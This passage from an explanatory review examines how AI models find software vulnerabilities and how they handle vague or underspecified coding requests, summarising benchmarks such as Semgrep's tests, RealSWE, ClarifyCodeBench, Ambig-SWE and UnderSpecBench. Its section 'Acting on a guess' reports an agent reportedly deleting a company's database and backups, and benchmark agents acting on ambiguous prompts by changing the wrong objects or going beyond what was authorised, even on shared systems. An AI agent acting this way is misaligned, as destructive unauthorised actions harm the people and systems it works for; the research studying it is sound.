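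Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components, and it found 96% of 28 past vulnerabilities in one and all seven in the other. Microsoft's source code is private, but it publishes notices about the vulnerabilities it fixes, and it designed MDASH's agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their fixes. The 96% also depended partly on an add-on with expert knowledge of that component's file format, which Microsoft says general models should not be expected to know. This fits Schneier and Lie's point about expertise.

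The 16 new Windows vulnerabilities are better evidence, because neither the code nor the answers were public. One is a race in the network code, in which a thread uses an object that another thread may already have freed. As in Linux, this was a known type of mistake in a new combination.

Results from industrial and embedded systems are weaker. Anthropic reports that, in outside tests, an early version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert over ten hours, but did not complete one on a simulated industrial environment within its token limit. Schneier and Lie would predict this difference, but the industrial simulation may also have been harder.

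*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that agents examining firmware, the software built into devices, could not correctly pinpoint vulnerabilities unless people told them how to validate their findings. One agent reported weak Bluetooth encryption because it had found blank and constant keys in the firmware. It corrected its report after recorded traffic showed that the device did not encrypt anything and never used that code. Models make similar mistakes on ordinary code when they only read it, so this is not clear evidence that unfamiliarity was the cause.

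The same work suggests that unusual software is often more familiar than it looks. The agents first identified which open-source projects the firmware probably contained, looked for bugs in their public source code, and then checked whether the firmware had the same bugs. A fair test of Schneier and Lie's claim would require planting the same bugs in a popular open-source program and in a private program of similar length and complexity, which none of these tests did.

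### Finding the place and recognising the bug

A model may also miss a bug in familiar code because it does not look closely at the right lines. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this with two bugs that Mythos Preview found, one in OpenBSD and one in FreeBSD, a related operating system. Semgrep gave five other models either the whole file or only the function with the bug, and ran each model eight times. The table shows the number of runs in which a model named the right function as its main finding and explained at least part of the fault.

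| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

The code was the same in both conditions, so unfamiliarity cannot explain why most models did so much better when given a single function. o3 also did worse in Heelan's experiments when he gave it more code. Some of the zero scores also understate how close the model came. In seven of its eight runs on the whole FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 reached the right function, but only after reporting a different bug.

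The models did not fully recognise the OpenBSD bug either. Semgrep divided it into three components, and the models nearly always missed the same one, apparently the arithmetic overflow that makes the bug possible. Only four of the 40 runs on the single function mentioned that component. In one of those four, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned all three components but concluded that the code was safe.

This is relevant to a dispute about how unusual Mythos Preview is. The security company AISLE had reported that small, cheap models could find many of the same bugs. Semgrep objects that AISLE's prompts described how the bugs worked, which removed most of the difficulty. But Semgrep's own prompt asked for "the vulnerability", which implied that there was one. Semgrep also doesn't report testing the models on repaired versions of the functions, which would show how often they flag correct code.

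Semgrep's experiment is also a weak test of whether the older models could have found these bugs in a full search. Each older model had eight runs, while Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD and let it run the program to check possible bugs. A model that finds a bug in 1% of its runs has about a 92% chance of missing it in all eight.

Semgrep, which sells code analysis tools, recommends using such tools to select suspicious places for a model to examine. That advice suits its business, but the results do support narrowing the search. Developers can narrow it only if they can choose the right function before they know where the bug is.

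## Vague instructions

A model may do a task correctly when the request is precise but do the wrong thing when it is vague. This is informally called the fuzzy-prompt problem. Researchers usually speak of underspecified prompts, which leave out information needed to tell which result the user wants. A model can fail on a vague request because it is sensitive to wording, because the request lacks necessary information, or because the model makes a default assumption that the user does not share. Only sensitivity to wording is plainly a failure to generalise, but the other two can look like one because real requests are much less tidy than test questions.

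### Three causes in one request

Suppose a program sells tickets for a hall with 100 seats. Several threads add to a counter of tickets sold, without a lock, and a programmer asks a model to "make this counter thread-safe".

Another programmer might write that two threads sometimes lose each other's updates to the counter. A lock around the addition removes this data race, however the programmer describes it. If a model adds the lock after one request but not the other, it has failed to generalise across wordings. Earlier models failed similarly on puzzles with altered details.

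The request may also lack information. Suppose the program checks that the counter is below 100 before it adds one. If reading and adding each take the lock separately, two threads can both read 99 and both sell a ticket, bringing the total to 101. To prevent this, the check and the addition have to happen as a single step. The counter's code does not show whether another part of the program makes this check. A model can find out if it can open the other files, but if it has only the counter's code, it needs the user to tell it, however well it generalises.

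Finally, the model may assume that the programmer wants the usual solution, a lock around each operation. The programmer may have wanted an atomic addition, which needs no lock, because hundreds of threads use the counter and would have to wait for one another. The model overlooked evidence of this preference if the rest of the program uses atomic operations. If the preference exists only in the programmer's head, the model could not have inferred it, but it could have stated its assumption.

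A vague request can therefore limit how often any model succeeds. If 70% of the people who send it want a lock and 30% want an atomic addition, a model that answers without asking can satisfy at most 70% of them. As with concept shift, the same input has different right answers, and the input doesn't show which one applies.

### The style and content of real requests

To separate the effects of wording and missing information, researchers have to change one and keep the other the same. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) did this with tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real bug reports and feature requests with tests for checking the solutions. They first compared the task texts with 718 requests developers typed to coding agents. About 88% of the developers' requests contained only the problem, sometimes with an extra such as a link, compared with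 7% of the benchmark texts. The wording was casual in 87% of the developers' requests, while 94% of the benchmark texts were formal.

The researchers then had GPT-5.4 split the text of 381 tasks into parts, such as the observed failure and the desired behaviour, and rewrite them in a casual style. The resulting prompts resemble developers' requests in content and tone, although a model wrote them. On average, seven models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer tasks with the short, casual versions than with the original texts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the seven, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%.

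The next table shows which changes caused the loss, averaged over four of the models.

| Change to the request | Type of task | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Casual style, all information kept | bug fixes | 0.0 points |
| Casual style, all information kept | new features | −1.8 points |
| No extra notes, environment details or steps to reproduce the bug | bug fixes | −1.8 points |
| No description of the desired behaviour | bug fixes | −8.0 points |
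| No reason for wanting the feature | new features | −3.4 points |

In this experiment, leaving out the desired behaviour was a much bigger problem than casual wording. It significantly worsened the results of all four models, while none of the differences due to style was statistically significant. For example, if a developer reports only that a program crashes on empty input, the repaired program could return an empty result or an error message, and the tests may accept only one of them.

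The effect of wording may be larger in practice, because GPT-5.4 kept error messages, file names and code unchanged, while a hurried developer might get them wrong. The tasks are also public, so a model may have recalled some of the fixes, which would make missing information look less harmful than it is. Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

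### When removing detail helps

Leaving out a detail does little harm if the rest of the prompt implies it. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, tested ten models on two sets of programming problems. HumanEval has 164 short tasks with brief descriptions. The 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems come from programming contests and include detailed rules, input limits and worked examples. The table shows the average change in the share of problems solved, in percentage points.

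| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing and formatting errors | about −1 | −0.4 |

One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible sum of *n* distinct positive whole numbers, no two of which add up to *k*. The researchers removed the words "distinct positive". A careful reader can still recover them, because the prompt gives the answer for *n* = 5 and *k* = 4 as 18, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6, and because there would be no smallest sum if negative numbers were allowed.

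Removing a detail also turned some wrong answers into right ones. With one requirement removed, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 54 LiveCodeBench problems that it had failed before, and failed 69 that it had solved. Akli and colleagues attribute many of the improvements to the removal of misleading cues. In one problem, a traveller has to visit every city in a road network by the shortest route. The right method doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the longest path between two cities, which gives 18 − 7 = 11 in the example. A model subtracted the longest single road instead and got 18 − 4 = 14. The model used the right method after the researchers deleted the line that limited each road's length to one billion. They suggest that the large number had made the model focus on arithmetic overflow and choose a memorised but unsuitable solution.

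That explanation is plausible for single cases, but the evidence for a general pattern is weak. Akli and colleagues emphasise 47 cases in which at least two models improved on a problem and none got worse. If each model's gains and losses had been spread randomly across the problems, there would have been roughly 60 such cases. Their totals also imply that typing and formatting errors fixed 296 answers across the ten models, about as many as removing a requirement did (294). Typing errors do not usually remove a misleading cue. A simpler explanation is that almost any change to a prompt can lead a model to a different solution, which is sometimes better.

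This instability is a form of sensitivity to wording that average scores don't show. Vaguer words lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score on LiveCodeBench by only 1.2 points but changed the outcome on 116 problems, or 11%. The casual rewrites in *RealSWE* may also have changed many individual results, even though their average effect was close to zero.

### Whether models ask

When instructions leave out information, a model can ask for it. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 419 LiveCodeBench problems with one to three necessary details deleted. For example, "the square of A + B" can mean (A + B)² or A² + B. Six models could either write the program or ask a question, for up to six rounds. If a question matched one of the deleted details, the model received the answer.

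All the models scored between 7.8 and 19.8 percentage points lower than with the full descriptions. GPT-5 fell from 52.5% to 41.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 48.8% to 38.2%. The problems required an average of 1.65 questions, but GPT-5 asked only 0.70 and Claude 0.29. Letting Claude reason at length did not make it ask more. When the researchers supplied all the questions and answers, the models did almost as well as with the full descriptions.

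One type of missing detail was the order of operations and whether several updates happen as a single step, as with the separate check and addition in the ticket counter. Without extended reasoning, three of the five models tested never asked the necessary question about this type of detail.

However, the model made some errors even when the prompt contained the information it needed. In one problem, a stack starts with 100 cards, and each of up to 100 instructions adds a card or removes the top one. The researchers deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card. The model then wrote a program that started with an empty stack and crashed. The prompt still said that there were 100 cards, so the model could have solved the problem without asking. This error is therefore better evidence of poor generalisation than a wrong guess about an ambiguous formula.

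*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could also explore a project's code. GPT-4o shortened 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, removing much of the technical detail. The agents received the full issue, the short version alone, or the short version with access to a simulated user who could answer questions from the full text. In the third case, the prompt required them to ask questions.

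Asking questions helped all six models, raising the number of solved issues by up to 74% over the short version alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These figures somewhat overstate how much of the missing text the models recovered, because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing, and the full issues did not necessarily state this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 60% of the issues where it learned which files to change and 38% of the others.

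In a second experiment, the agents received either a full or a shortened issue and had to decide for themselves whether to ask about it. The table shows how often they failed to ask about a shortened issue and how often they asked about a full one.

| Model | Failed to ask, when told it could | Failed to ask, when told that questions were critical | Asked unnecessarily, when told that questions were critical |
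|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 asked for clarification fairly reliably when it needed to and rarely otherwise. Llama asked about almost everything once the prompt encouraged it, which is no evidence that it could recognise when details were missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. It sometimes filled in missing details from its own knowledge, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that correct guesses inflated its score. Since the issues are public, it may have been recalling the original text when it guessed correctly.

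Software can also look for gaps. *CONTRA* (2026) describes an earlier method, ClarifyGPT, in which a model writes several programs for the same request. The software runs them on the same inputs and asks questions based on how their results differ. This detects a gap when the model fills it in different ways. It would not help the programmer who wanted an atomic addition, because a program with a lock and one with an atomic addition give the same count.

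### Which missing details matter

An agent that asks about every missing detail is also a nuisance, because many gaps are harmless. If a folder contains only one spreadsheet, an agent doesn't need its name. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore ran experiments to find which gaps matter. They removed details from long tasks in three existing tests and had agents attempt each version several times. Of the 285 versions they kept, agents always failed 121 because of the missing detail, got varying results on 94, and always succeeded on 70.

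They then compared agents with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The next table gives the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests the use of external tools and services.

| Test and model | Full instructions | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
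| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |

Some SWE-bench Pro tasks appeared in several shortened versions and others in only one, so GPT-5.2's 91% does not mean that it did better with details missing. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of its attempts on that test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, which probably explains why only GPT-5.2 benefited.

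The drop from 100% exaggerates the effect of missing details. The researchers kept only tasks that each of three reference models, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, solved at least once. A model that solves a task a third of the time has a 70% chance of meeting this requirement in three attempts, but a 30% chance of failing all three if it tries again with the same instructions. The researchers also chose how many harmful gaps to include. The gain from asking is more informative because both groups of agents worked from the same shortened instructions.

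How readily an agent asks questions also depends on what its prompt says about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when the prompt said the user was waiting to answer, but 124 when it said the user was very busy. It completed less of the work when it asked fewer questions. Its reluctance to ask was therefore partly a response to the prompt, rather than an inability to notice missing information.

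Vague wording can do more harm than a missing detail. When the researchers replaced a file's name with "the file", agents often confidently chose a file, but when they deleted the reference, agents sometimes asked for clarification. "Thread-safe" may have the same effect as "the file", because it sounds like a complete requirement and gives the model little reason to ask what the programmer means.

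### Requirements that nobody wrote down

In these experiments, researchers removed information from complete texts, but real requests can have gaps from the start. For *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) collected 163 bug reports and feature requests from 31 Python and Java projects and kept their original wording. They used GPT-5.4 to compare each request with the discussion, the developers' solution and the tests, and to identify requirements that the request did not fully state. Two of the researchers checked the results. The average request had about 4.5 such requirements.

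One user reported that a data-cleaning program removed spaces at the start and end of text when it imported TSV files, even with that option turned off. The fix also had to leave the import of CSV files, a similar format, unchanged, though the report didn't say so. A programmer could infer this because the report mentions only TSV files, but might overlook it if both formats share the same code.

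An agent that gets each unstated point right 80% of the time would get all 4.5 right in only about 37% of tasks, if its errors were independent. Three coding agents, each tested with six models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, solved an average of 31.5% of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues identify missed requirements as the most common cause of failure. Failures from this cause made up 24.5% to 46.0% of all attempts, depending on the agent and model.

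These failures are hard to classify by cause. If an agent could have learned a requirement from the project's code, it failed to use the available evidence. But some unstated points may be choices the developers made, and another solution could have been just as good. The 31.5% figure also does not show how many tasks the agents would have solved if every requirement had been written down.

Tests with hidden answers have the same weakness. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) points out that when a request has two reasonable readings, the tests accept only one, so a program that follows the other counts as wrong even if a user would have accepted it. The researchers therefore wrote two reference programs for each task, one for each reading, and accepted both.

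Researchers also leave gaps in prompts that they write specially for a test. *TestJack* (2026) examined 113 tasks from DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs, and found 29 with underspecified prompts. It counts a prompt as underspecified if the prompt omits a requirement that most of the successful models also skip. In two of these tasks, every solution examined passed the official tests but failed a new test based on the reference solution. The prompt never asked for the behaviour that the new test checked, so the failures were not evidence of a fault in the solutions. Evaluators need to check that the prompt contained the requirement before they treat a failure as evidence of poor generalisation.

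### Acting on a guess

There is usually time to correct a wrong guess about code, but an agent that manages a running system may delete something immediately. In 2026, an agent working on a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, reportedly deleted the company's main database and its backups.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents go beyond what the user authorised. It covers 69 kinds of task, such as deleting an old branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) or restarting a service. Each task has 32 versions, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how clearly they identify its target, and whether a mistake would affect a small area or a shared system. The files and the right action are the same in every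 version of a task, and a program checks what the agent changed.

The researchers tested three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4, in five combinations of model and harness. The agents could act without asking for permission. The table compares the clearest prompts with the vaguest, or the least dangerous with the most dangerous.

| What varied | Agent acted | Actions that were correct and went no further than necessary |
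|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Clarity of the intended action | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
| Possible extent of the damage | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

When the agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases, depending on the combination. The share of all attempts was lower, at 27.0% to 46.3%, because the agents often did nothing.

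The test's design partly explains the fall to 8.6%. If a prompt says "the old one" and several objects fit, only one counts as right, and no model can identify it. More worryingly, the agents still acted on almost 60% of such prompts instead of asking for clarification. They acted nearly as often when a mistake could damage a shared system.

Models varied widely in how often they asked a question. Haiku asked in 38.3% of its attempts in one harness and 44.5% in another, whereas DeepSeek V4 asked in only 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of attempts in OpenAI's own harness but in 10.5% with a different one. Changing the harness does not improve a model's understanding of the request, so many of these errors depended on whether the system encouraged the model to ask. Ji and colleagues tested smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic, not their strongest ones, and turned off the confirmation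 step that would stop some of these actions in practice.

### Why a short request is enough to find bugs

Anthropic's request to Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability was also short, but any serious vulnerability would satisfy it. The model could test each possibility by trying to make the program crash, so it was useful to try many and discard those that failed.

A request to make the ticket counter thread-safe has no such signal. A version with separate locks compiles and passes a test that counts additions, but can still sell 101 tickets. If the programmer adds the missing requirement that the program must never sell more than 100 tickets, a model checker can search for an interleaving that breaks this rule, and the agent can correct its own work.

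The same difference appears in bug finding when a crash is not enough to identify the bug. In Anthropic's test on logic bugs, described earlier, Mythos 5 found far more bugs when the researchers stated the rule the program was supposed to follow.
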